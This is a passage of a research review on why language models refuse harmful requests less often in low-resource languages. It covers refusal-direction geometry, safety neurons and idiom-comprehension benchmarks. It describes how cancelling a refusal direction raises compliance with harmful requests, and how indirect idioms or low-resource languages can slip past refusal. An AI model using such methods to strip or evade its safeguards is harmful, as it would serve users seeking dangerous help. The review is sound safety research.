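$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means that the groups are far apart, and 0 means that a request is no closer to its own group than to the other. Llama's average was 0.50 in English but 0.22 in German, 0.24 in Thai and 0.23 in Chinese. An English request was roughly twice as far from the other group as from its own, and a German one roughly 1.3 times as far. Gemma, which had the smallest gaps in compliance, also had the most even scores (0.31 in English and 0.28 or 0.29 in German, Thai and Chinese).

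Yoruba fits this pattern less well. Llama's silhouette score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests lie close together, which raises the score even though they also lie close to the harmless ones. That is plausible, but it means that a silhouette score alone isn't enough to predict whether a model will refuse.

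### From "universal" to "graded"

Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested whether it was a special case by extending PolyRefuse to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is largely intelligible to Persian speakers but is written in Cyrillic.

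| | English | Belarusian | Yoruba | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 4.9% | 24.7% | 61.5% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Silhouette score | 0.356 | 0.169 | 0.085 | 0.046 | 0.065 |

This time, separation and refusal go together almost perfectly, even in Yoruba. The Belarusian refusal direction is close to the English one, but the Bashkir direction is nearly at right angles to the English one at the layer where Ivanova compared them, with a cosine of about −0.01.

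Ivanova then tested whether a direction from one language controls refusal in another, by cancelling it and counting how many more harmful requests the model answered. In Tajik the model already answered 92%, so even a perfect result could add only eight percentage points. To allow for this ceiling, Ivanova divided the rise in compliance by the largest rise possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

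A Δ of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared, and 0 means no change. With the Belarusian direction, compliance in Bashkir rose from 87.9% to 89.5%, so Δ is 0.016 ÷ 0.121, or 0.13. The English direction raised it to 97.7%, for a Δ of 0.81. The English direction thus controls most of the little refusal in Bashkir, while the Belarusian direction seems to control hardly any.

Such values are uncertain where refusals are rare. If Ivanova used the same 572 test requests, the model refused only about 70 in Bashkir, and the 0.13 comes from about nine of them. Ivanova's confidence interval for the 89.5% runs from 86.9% to 92.1%, so Δ could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.35.

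Ivanova concludes that universality is "graded rather than binary". Directions from English and Belarusian transfer broadly, while those from Bashkir and Tajik fail to control refusal reliably in any language. The results support the conclusion about grading better than the one about Tajik. Cancelling the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (Δ = 0.63), a large effect for a direction described as unreliable. The Bashkir direction had a Δ of 0.25 in Belarusian and almost no effect in English. The effects seem to vary by degree, with no clear divide between languages that share the signal and languages that lack it.

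Strengthening the English direction also suggests that the languages share a refusal signal. It cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can evidently refuse even in languages where it usually complies, if the signal is strong enough. The Bashkir direction resembles the English one more at later layers, and the Tajik direction does so at earlier ones, so comparing directions at a single layer may understate how much the languages share.

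These results come from one model and rely on Google's translations. Ivanova checked the translations, drawing on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones. If a translation garbled a harmful request, the model's failure to refuse it would be weak evidence of a safety problem.

### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

Poor separation suggests that the model doesn't recognise the harm. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the model often recognises the harm but fails to refuse. In the earlier formula for refusal, the first explanation means that P(H given U) falls, and the second means that P(A given U, H) falls.

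They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and used the same three models as Wang and colleagues. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They seldom refused harmless requests in either group. Refusal rates varied widely between models. In Amharic, Gemma refused 73% of harmful requests, while Qwen refused 4%, slightly below its rate for harmless ones.

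Aziz and colleagues computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. They evaluated the scores by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. The scores of harmful requests had dropped, as the squid letter's did in the invented example, but they were still mostly higher than those of harmless requests.

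This is compatible with the low silhouette scores. A silhouette score counts distance in every dimension, so wide scatter at right angles to the refusal direction lowers it. The projection ignores that scatter, so harmful and harmless requests can be easy to tell apart along the refusal direction even when they look mixed together overall.

If the signal is present but weak, strengthening it should help. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier to determine when to strengthen it, and adjusted the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Refusal of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose to 67.2%, and the models also refused 12.7% of harmless requests. The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. Without them, the method made Llama worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

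Of Gemma's remaining failures, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had labeled harmless. Of Qwen's, 68% were requests that the classifier had labeled harmful but Qwen answered even with the stronger signal. "Action failure" therefore describes Qwen better than Gemma, and the paper's title is too broad for its results.

PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless requests differ in subject as well as in harm, because the harmless ones come from a collection of everyday instructions. A direction that separates requests about crime from requests about cooking would get a high AUC even if it did not represent harm. This is a greater concern with indirection, since an idiom can change the apparent subject of a request.

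### Intact but not triggered

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used a stricter comparison. It matched each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and similar length, replacing only the harmful phrase. It then translated the pairs into 17 other languages, grouped into four tiers by amount of training data, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

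A simple classifier trained on the models' activations could still pick out the harmful requests in the top three tiers, with AUCs of at least 0.85. These tiers include Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian, in which the models often complied. Ifebi and colleagues conclude, much as Aziz and colleagues do, that the refusal mechanism in these languages is "intact but untriggered". They treat refusal as a threshold, and argue that the harm signal points too far from the refusal direction to cross it.

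The signal broke down in the lowest tier. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier's performance fell towards chance in the later layers. In Guaraní, an indigenous South American language, harmful and harmless requests overlapped more than in any other language tested. A shared refusal mechanism may therefore have little to respond to in these languages.

The Yoruba result conflicts with the findings of Aziz and colleagues, who tested two of the same models and found that harm remained readable. The matched pairs may explain the difference, since they remove clues about subject matter. The choice of layer may also explain it, because Aziz and colleagues measured the middle layers and the breakdown in *Minionese* came in late ones. Running the matched pairs and the everyday instructions through the same analysis would show how much of the readable "harm" is really subject matter, but nobody seems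 to have done this.

Ifebi and colleagues found no case in which a strong enough harm signal arrived and the model then suppressed it, but they inferred this from the geometry without changing the activity to test it. The experiments that strengthened the direction tested this more directly. Their results mostly support the finding, since a stronger signal brought back many refusals, but Qwen's remaining failures suggest that something after the signal can also go wrong.

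### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

Models may recognise that a request is harmful in one step and produce the words of a refusal in another. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) traced both steps in Sarvam-30B, an open Indian model, in English and five Indian languages. It also paired each harmful request with a matching harmless one.

In the middle layers, the refusal direction in English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with its counterparts in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. A classifier identified the language of the request 99.6% of the time at an early layer but only 40% of the time at this depth, so much of what distinguishes the languages was no longer present in the model's activations. The arrows differed more in length, which was 37.4 for English and between 22 and 25 for the other languages. As in the invented example, the shorter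 arrows point the same way but leave harmful requests closer to harmless ones.

Kompella and Mahajan also compared the model's activity when it refused with its activity when it complied. The difference was almost at right angles to the refusal direction and largest in the last layers, and it was much less similar across languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, or experts. In the middle of the network, English shared between five and seven of its ten most harm-related experts with each Indian language. In the last layer, it shared at most two.

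The two steps are still connected. When Kompella and Mahajan kept adding the harm signal while the model wrote its answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, along with 4% of the harmless ones. Adding the signal only once did not change the output. So recognising harm seems to set off a refusal that the model builds up word by word, partly with language-specific components. That account may apply only to models that reason in writing before they answer, as Sarvam does. The second model they examined showed the same loss of shared experts by the last layer, but it does not reason this way, so they could not use it to test the rest of the account.

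The measured similarity between directions depends heavily on the method. A cosine of 0.90 is an angle of about 26 degrees, but *Minionese* reports angles of 40 to 65 degrees from English even for languages like French and Chinese, and nearly 90 degrees in the lowest tier. It compares classifiers trained separately in each language, which can perform equally well while using different features. Averages usually vary less, so the smaller angles are probably more accurate for well-resourced languages.

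### Shared neurons and pathways

A direction summarises the activity of a whole layer. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual parts that produce it. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, they searched two models for "safety neurons", which matter for harmful requests but much less for ordinary ones. Fewer than 0.3% of neurons played this role both in English and in another language. The models were safer in languages that shared more of these neurons with English. Disabling the shared neurons made the models less safe in those languages, while disabling the same number of random neurons made little difference.

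Zhang and colleagues conclude that other languages rely strictly on this English-aligned core. Their figures suggest a looser dependence, because disabling all of the safety neurons did roughly three to six times as much damage as disabling only the shared ones. The two averages cover slightly different sets of languages, but the difference is large enough that neurons not shared with English could also contribute substantially.

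Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, studied connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers, which they call safety pathways. Languages whose pathways overlapped more with the English ones were again safer. In one of their examples, a model answers a general-knowledge question correctly and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. They take this to mean that the model understands the language but fails to route the request through the right pathway. The example is weak evidence of comprehension, though, because a model can answer a common factual question correctly and still misinterpret a less familiar request.

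The pathways are hard to interpret as separate parts because their effects don't simply add up. In Qwen3 8B, disabling only the shared pathways did more damage than disabling the full set that includes them. Both teams also defined sharing as overlap with English, so neither method would detect safety mechanisms that, say, Thai and Bengali share with each other but not with English.

### When safety is tied to a language

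In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) asked whether a model's safety features are separate from the features that identify the language. They studied eight languages in the same versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that Wang and colleagues tested, and compared the directions of the five strongest features of each kind.

In Llama and Qwen, features linked to harmful answers overlapped most with language features in the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest. The average similarity there was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical directions, and it reached 0.57 for Hindi in Qwen. In Gemma, the average was about 0.1. This difference affected what happened when the researchers suppressed the harm features for Hindi. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma kept answering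 in Hindi.

Gemma also had the smallest language gaps in PolyRefuse. A signal that depends less on language would plausibly transfer better, but three models are too few to establish this. Part of the contrast could also come from the tools, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own feature-finding networks for Llama and Qwen but used published ones for Gemma.

Their most surprising result is that English was the most isolated of the eight languages. Its safety features had less in common with those of other languages than, for example, Arabic's had with Russian's. This seems at odds with the success of English-only training in the RefusEU experiment. One possible explanation is that languages share safety features mostly in the middle layers, as they did in Llama and Gemma, and that the late layers turn a shared signal into language-specific output. This would match what Kompella and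 Mahajan saw in Sarvam.

### What a shared signal means for an idiom

None of these studies tested indirection, so applying their findings to it is an inference. A shared refusal signal can help with a figurative request only if the model represents the request as harmful. If the model interprets "fry her squid" literally, the request should score about as low on the refusal direction as the recipe does, even if the languages share that direction closely.

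The low-resource results suggest that a model can understand a request well enough to help while its harm signal stays below the refusal threshold, even when the request is plain. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 5.3 to 4 would make the model refuse the idiom, which scores 4.4, and still answer the recipe request, which scores 2.4. But if the idiom scored 2.6, a threshold low enough to make the model refuse it would also make the model refuse ordinary requests. The only good fix then would be to make the model better at recognizing the idiom.

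The test requests were mostly literal ones translated from English. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's questions are less openly malicious than most, but they are indirect about their purpose and don't depend on an idiom or riddle. Machine translation also tends to produce plain wording, so it is unlikely to translate "dismiss someone" into the Chinese idiom "fry their squid". To test the inference, researchers could score plain and idiomatic versions of the same request at several layers, add a harmless request with the same idiom, and separately ask the model what the idiom means. If the harmful idiomatic request scored low but the model explained the idiom correctly, that would suggest the model understood the Chinese but failed to recognise the harm.

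## How well do models understand figurative speech from other cultures?

The strongest commercial models can pick out the right meaning of most well-known idioms, even in many low-resource languages. They do less well when they have to explain a dialect expression in their own words or judge where it fits, and small open models sometimes do no better than guessing. A model can't recognise the harm in a request it misreads, so these results show where models could refuse harmful indirect requests.

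### Selling water to water-sellers

Egyptians tell each other not to sell water in the village of the water-sellers, a proverb that means "don't try to outsmart the experts". Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Understanding* that water-sellers once lived together and carried water from the Nile to other neighbourhoods, so a newcomer who tried to sell it in their village found no buyers. A model that read the proverb literally would take it as advice about the water trade.

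Saudis have almost the same proverb, which *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) explains as not selling people what they already have. Both interpretations are reasonable, but a model that gave one could lose marks on a test that expected the other.

Scores depend even more on the task, which may be to choose an expression's meaning from a list, explain it freely or use it in a suitable place. Choosing is easiest because the right answer is among the options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct one of two explanations for 95% of 150 fairly familiar Egyptian idioms. When Attia and colleagues had 22 models write their own explanations of idioms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet again did best but averaged only 2.93 out of 5.

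### Idioms in 18 languages

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,278 idioms that native speakers collected in 18 languages and dialects. Each idiom appears in a sentence and in a short conversation, and most are used both figuratively and literally. The model reads the passage and chooses among four meanings (the figurative one, the literal one and a wrong version of each), so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

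The high-resource group is Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and the medium group is Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic. The low-resource group has 12 members, including Persian, Tamil, Kazakh, Yoruba and Egyptian Arabic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Figurative: high | Figurative: medium | Figurative: low | Literal: high | Literal: medium | Literal: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
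| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 40.2 | 72.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 86.7 | 35.2 | 76.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.9 | 96.2 | 76.4 | 43.8 | 71.7 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 29.3 | 43.1 | 49.0 | 33.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.3 | 36.3 | 27.1 | 25.7 | 32.8 | 28.9 |

Gemini had the highest overall score, 75.5%, which looks mediocre only because it often misinterpreted phrases that the speaker meant literally. This is probably because it leans heavily towards idiomatic readings. Given an idiom with no context and a choice between its two meanings, it had a strong bias towards the figurative one.

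Flaws in the test may explain some of the models' errors. The annotators wrote the answer options to fit the conversations, and some literal options suit the matching sentence poorly, especially in Japanese. But native speakers of nine of the languages answered 94% of a sample correctly, compared with 81% for the best commercial model in each language, so most of the questions have a clear answer.

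This mistake is more likely to cause over-refusal than harm, as when a model declines to give the pregnant colleague her squid recipe.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, chose the correct figurative meaning of an idiom 43% of the time in the low-resource group when given no context, compared with 92.5% for Gemini. Almheiri and colleagues then gave Llama a passage and told it the idiom's meaning in English. It still failed to pick the matching option about a quarter of the time, so some of its trouble is with the languages themselves.

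The models' scores varied widely across all the Yoruba questions. Gemini scored 79.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 52.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B (25.4%) and Gemma 3 27B (23.9%) were at chance. In the PolyRefuse tests, the same Llama model was recorded as complying with 83% of plain harmful requests in Yoruba. Some of those responses may well have been failures to engage with the request, though a model could understand plain Yoruba without knowing its idioms.

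Context helps a little. In the low-resource group, the nine models' average score rose from 47% with a single sentence to 54% with a conversation, although the better-fitting options may explain part of the rise. If the effect is real, a model may understand an idiom in a long harmful request that it would miss in a short one.

### Explaining proverbs and dialect

In *WISDOM*, the largest proverb test, Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) collected 39,838 proverbs from 30 languages and regional varieties, more than half of which are varieties of Arabic. They asked seven models to explain proverbs in one English sentence, and native speakers rated some of the explanations from 1 to 5. A 3 means the explanation gets the basic meaning right but lacks depth or contains filler, while a 2 covers literal translations and wrong cultural contexts.

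Converted back to that scale, the average scores were 4.1 for Gemini 3 Flash, 3.8 for GPT-5.4, 3.6 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 3.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The three small open models did much worse, with 2.3 for Qwen3 8B and 2.0 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Chafik and colleagues describe this as a gap between proprietary and open models, but they attribute it largely to size. They count DeepSeek V4 Flash as proprietary, while another benchmark lists it as open.

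Averaged over seven models, explanations of proverbs scored about 4 in English and Italian, 3.7 in Mandarin and 2.4 in Moroccan Arabic. Kashmiri scored lowest, at 1.4. Hindi's score of 1.7 is odd for a language with hundreds of millions of speakers, since Luxembourgish scored 2.7. The ratings cover only ten proverbs per variety, but Hindi did just as badly in an automatic comparison on 100 proverbs. One possible cause is a fault in the Hindi data.

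The small samples also make it hard to rank dialects. Emirati proverbs had one of the lowest ratings of any Arabic variety in WISDOM, but they were among the easiest in Attia and colleagues' tests, which also had only about ten proverbs per dialect. Models did poorly on Mauritanian proverbs in both studies.

WISDOM's other two tasks are weaker tests of comprehension. When models had to sort proverbs into 20 themes, the best got 35% right, but human annotators agreed with each other only 56% of the time. When models had to supply an equivalent proverb in another language, none matched the reference exactly more than 1.4% of the time, but requiring an exact match is far too strict. For a Chinese proverb about not accepting pay you haven't earned, Gemini offered the French *on n'a rien sans rien* ("you get nothing for nothing"), which didn't match because the reference had *pour* instead of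 *sans*.

Newer models also struggled with everyday Saudi speech. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues at the company Perle asked four models 31 questions in Saudi dialect. Native speakers gave points for each part of a correct explanation and took points away for errors. Kimi K3 averaged 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%.

Some of the expressions are easy to misread in comic ways. "May God whiten your face" is warm thanks and has nothing to do with skin colour, and what looks like "blue the grocery" means dash to the shop and come back. Other expressions matter more for safety. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues point out that a literal blessing can be a veiled threat. In one of their questions, a man says "it will turn out well" as he leaves a quarrel, and the user wants to know whether to feel reassured.

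These scores can't be read as the share of what Saudis say that the models understood, because the researchers made the set harder by revising or dropping any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial run. The marking also penalised poor formatting, unnecessary detail and the wrong level of formality, so a model could lose many points and still know what a user wanted. Of the 466 errors recorded, only 52 were hallucinations, meaning invented or confidently false information, while 174 were answers whose framing or tone misled without being outright false. But the worst answers were badly wrong, and every model scored below zero on at least one question.

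### Knowing an expression and using it

Attia and colleagues compared how well models understand and use the same 150 Egyptian idioms. To test understanding, they had the model choose between two explanations of an idiom. To test use, they gave it a sentence with the idiom missing and had it choose which of two idioms belonged there. The average score was 78.5% for understanding and 64.5% for use.

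That drop is larger than it looks, because guessing gives 50% on both tasks. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then:

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

By this estimate, the average model knew 57% of the meanings but only 29% of the uses.

| Model | Chose the right meaning | Chose the right idiom | Estimated meanings known | Estimated uses known |
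|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.3% | 85.3% | 91% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 84.0% | 91% | 68% |
| ALLaM 7B (built for Arabic) | 85.3% | 68.7% | 71% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 52.7% | 55% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 54.0% | 20% | 8% |

Part of the gap may come from differences in the two tasks' wrong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the false explanations without seeing the idioms, while a native speaker hand-picked the false idioms to be plausible. But the small models scored close to chance on use, and tougher wrong answers are unlikely to explain all of that.

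Models could evidently understand proverbs they hadn't memorised. They supplied the missing last word of 75% of English proverbs but only 11% of Arabic ones, yet they chose the right explanation for 91% of the English proverbs and 87% of the Arabic ones.

Producing an idiom from its meaning is even harder. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, gave six models the meanings of 200 Persian idioms and proverbs and asked for the expressions. GPT-4.1 did best, with 60.5% correct, but 20.5% of its answers weren't real Persian expressions. For Qwen3 235B, 7% of answers were correct and 69.5% weren't real expressions.

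The researchers also made up 200 Persian expressions and asked the models whether they were genuine. One replaced the moon with the sun in a real saying about the moon not staying behind the clouds. GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5% of the fakes, averaged over two wordings of the question, compared with 61.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 83.3% for Gemma 3 27B.

All the expressions in this task were fake, so a model that called everything fake would have got a perfect score. That may explain why Qwen accepted only 20.8% of them despite knowing so few real ones. Accepting a fake doesn't show poor comprehension either, since a Persian speaker could easily work out what the sun version means.

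A user who makes an indirect request supplies the idiom, so the model only has to understand it. A model's ability to produce real idioms matters more to researchers who have it write their indirect test requests. If a fifth of the idioms were invented, a low refusal rate might only show that the model being tested had never seen them. Almheiri and colleagues had a related problem with conversations drafted by GPT-5. Its text in Yoruba, Minangkabau and Emirati Arabic was so poor that native speakers had to rewrite nearly all of it.

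### Hints in English, Chinese and Korean

People can also be indirect without using a set phrase. Someone who says the kitchen is a bit warm may want a window opened, and the listener has to work this out from the situation.

*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested this kind of inference with 943 multiple-choice questions in English and 943 in Mandarin. The questions cover eight skills, including understanding irony, metaphor, jokes and indirect answers. Most of the Mandarin questions are adapted from the English ones, with names, idioms and cultural references changed where necessary. The table shows average accuracy across the tasks, whose questions had two to five options each.

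| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.0% | 41.9% |

Cao and colleagues report that models from English-speaking developers did worse in Mandarin, while those from Chinese developers did slightly better. The first group consists of three Llama models and Gemini, and only the Llama models' scores dropped much, from an average of 57% to 44%. The result could therefore be due to Llama's training, which included relatively little non-English text, rather than to where the developers are based.

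Cao and colleagues took their hardest questions from the dialogue of an American and a Chinese sitcom, and also tested ten native speakers of each language. Gemini outscored the native speakers in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, which tested what Chinese speakers imply when they break conversational rules, it scored 90% and they scored 91%. Gemini may have partly relied on memorized dialogue, because the researchers changed the characters' names but kept the scripted wording, and the right answer for jokes was the original punchline. Most of the other models scored below the native speakers.

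When models got these questions wrong, they were more likely than people to have taken the words literally. Literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors on Chinese irony, compared with 15% of the native speakers' errors, though the speakers made only about 20 errors in total.

The Korean test also grades how indirect each request is. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave models an utterance and a picture of the situation, and asked them to choose the speaker's intention from four options. The table gives an example of each level of indirectness and the average accuracy of commercial models and of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

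| Level | Example | Korean, commercial | Korean, small open | English, commercial | English, small open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Can you open the window?" | 100% | 65% | 91% | 73% |
| 2 | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 84% | 42% | 98% | 77% |
| 3 | "The air feels stuffy." | 75% | 34% | 64% | 33% |

At the third level, the small models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 scored highest in both languages, with 88% in Korean and 93% in English. HyperCLOVA, a commercial Korean model, scored 79% in Korean and 78% in English. Training for Korean may have kept it from scoring lower in Korean than in English, but didn't bring it up to Gemini's level.

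The percentages are rough because there were only 57 Korean and 45 English questions. The link between indirectness and accuracy was statistically significant in English but not in Korean. The pictures also mattered less than Kim and colleagues intended. When they swapped the pictures at random, Gemini's Korean score fell only from 88% to 81%, so the model could answer most questions from the words alone.

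### Riddles

BiRdQA, a 2022 benchmark, tests models on about 15,000 English and Chinese riddles. But the riddles are multiple-choice, which makes them easier to solve than open-ended ones, and the benchmark predates all the models in this section.

*Adaptive Originality Filtering* (Le, Ziti and colleagues, 2025) used the collection to study how models write riddles. Native or proficient speakers rated the riddles of a specially trained GPT-4o at up to 4.92 out of 5 in Arabic and 3.64 in Japanese. Success at writing Arabic riddles is poor evidence that a model would understand a request phrased as one, because the writer of a riddle can start from the answer, while the solver has to find it.

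### Which results may be out of date

The Persian results are the most likely to have changed, since they come from models released in 2025 or earlier, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The Egyptian idiom results may also be outdated, and leading models already scored almost perfectly on choosing the idioms' meanings. But newer models don't always do better. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 83.3% on choosing the right idiom, slightly below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

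Developers have released successors to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, so the idiom and Korean scores may understate what the best models can do now. The Saudi test used the most recent models and is the best evidence that some dialect speech remained difficult in 2026. WISDOM is recent too, but two of its three small open models date from 2023 and 2024. Their low scores don't reliably predict how newer small models would perform, but they are relevant to the refusal experiments, many of which used Llama 3.1 8B.

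### Better understanding makes both refusal and harm easier

None of these benchmarks used harmful requests, and most asked the model directly what the expression meant. People making real requests don't do this, and a model that knows an expression may still fail to apply that knowledge. The scores are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on how often a model would understand the same expression when it is used in passing.

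Even so, the strongest models now understand common idioms so often that misunderstanding rarely prevents them from carrying out a harmful request. Whether one of them writes the squid letter depends mostly on whether it recognises the discrimination and treats it as a reason to refuse.

For weaker models, better comprehension could increase harmful compliance before reducing it. The invented weak model from earlier wrote only 13% of the letters. If its understanding rose from 30% to 90% and nothing else changed, it would refuse 51% of the requests but write 39% of the letters. To keep writing only 13%, it would have to recognise the harm in 90% of the requests it understood, up from 60%.

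## Is figurative meaning shared between languages inside a model?

Figurative meaning seems to be partly shared. Models appear to have some general skill with figurative language that works across several languages, but they still have to learn most expressions separately. This matters for indirection because a general skill learned in English might carry over to "fry her squid", while a memorised list of English idioms would not. None of the studies below measured refusal, so they apply to it only by analogy.

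### Euphemisms in Turkish and English

*When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (Biyik, Barak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model trained to spot euphemisms in one language can spot them in another. It uses 71 English and 70 Turkish expressions, most of which are euphemisms only in some contexts. "Disabled", for example, is a euphemism when it describes a veteran but not when it describes a firewall.

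They then split the expressions by whether the other language has an equivalent euphemism. Turkish has one for "pass away" (*vefat etmek*) but none for "the birds and the bees", which refers to sex education. About half of the expressions in each language had an equivalent, and each of the four resulting groups had roughly 1,000 example sentences.

The model was XLM-R, a small multilingual model that researchers use to classify text and not to write it. Biyik and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy on each group and tested it on all four, with no further training in the second language. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "euphemism" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of real euphemisms that it finds):

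$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect F1 score is 1, but a classifier that labels everything a euphemism still scores 0.67 if half of the examples are euphemisms, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

| Trained on | English, counterpart | English, no counterpart | Turkish, counterpart | Turkish, no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
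| English, counterpart | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| English, no counterpart | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Turkish, counterpart | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Turkish, no counterpart | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Labelling everything a euphemism | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The last row is not from the paper but follows from the share of euphemisms in each group.

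Training on euphemisms with counterparts in the other language helped XLM-R transfer from English to Turkish, but not from Turkish to English. On Turkish euphemisms with counterparts, the model scored 0.68 after training on English ones with counterparts and 0.52 after training on English ones without. When it was trained on Turkish and tested on English, the scores were 0.64 with counterparts and 0.66 without. Biyik and colleagues suggest that XLM-R transfers better from English because its initial training included much more English than Turkish.

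A simpler explanation for the 0.52 is that the model learned little from the English expressions without counterparts, so it had little to transfer to Turkish. It scored 0.62 on that group after training on it, below the 0.65 it reached after training on the other English group. The model trained on English expressions with counterparts also did slightly worse on the Turkish expressions that have them (0.68 against 0.70), though it should have done better if transfer depended on counterparts.

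The baseline is a simple classifier that uses XLM-R's representations from before fine-tuning, but the classifier itself learned from labelled examples, apparently from the same group as the test. The baseline's 0.72 on Turkish euphemisms with counterparts therefore benefited from Turkish examples, while the fine-tuned model's 0.68 did not. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that fine-tuning can harm transfer, but this comparison can't establish that.

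### Two confounds

The proportion of euphemisms differs between groups, and the models trained on English tended to answer "euphemism", which inflates F1 where most examples are euphemisms. The highest-scoring category, at 0.90, was Turkish employment expressions without English counterparts, which contains only two expressions and 45 sentences. Because 82% of those sentences were euphemistic, labelling all of them euphemisms would also score 0.90.

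If the F1 scores in the main table are for the euphemistic class, as this explanation implies, then none of the eight transfer scores beats labelling everything a euphemism. Accuracy does show a little transfer from English to Turkish. The models labelled 64% to 66% of the examples correctly, compared with 51% to 59% for always answering "euphemism".

The second confound is that Biyik and colleagues split their data by sentence, so the same expression could appear in both the training and the test data. A model could then score well within a language by memorising how speakers usually use each expression. It could not do this across languages, because the Turkish expressions never appeared in the English training data. The fall from 0.80 after Turkish training to 0.68 after English training may therefore overstate how much the change of language lowers the score.

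Some of the errors do look like memorisation. A Turkish euphemism for a coffin, *dört kollu*, literally means "four-armed", and the model labelled it a euphemism even in a sentence about a four-armed goddess. This resembles Kim and Kim's finding that refusal training can tie a stock reply to a particular word. Other errors come from gaps between the cultures. Turkish speakers normally refer to unemployment directly, and after training on Turkish, the model read "between jobs" literally. It also kept missing "second base", a euphemism for sexual activity taken from baseball.

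### Euphemisms in other languages

Earlier work on four languages gives clearer evidence of transfer. In *MEDs for PETs*, Lee, Chirino Trujillo and colleagues (2024) also used XLM-R but averaged the F1 scores for euphemistic and literal uses, so always giving the same answer scores only about 0.4. After training on English alone, the model scored 0.61 on Chinese, well below the 0.88 it reached after training on Chinese. After training on Chinese alone, it scored 0.65 on English, well below the 0.77 it reached after training on English. Both transfer scores are still well above the score for a constant answer.

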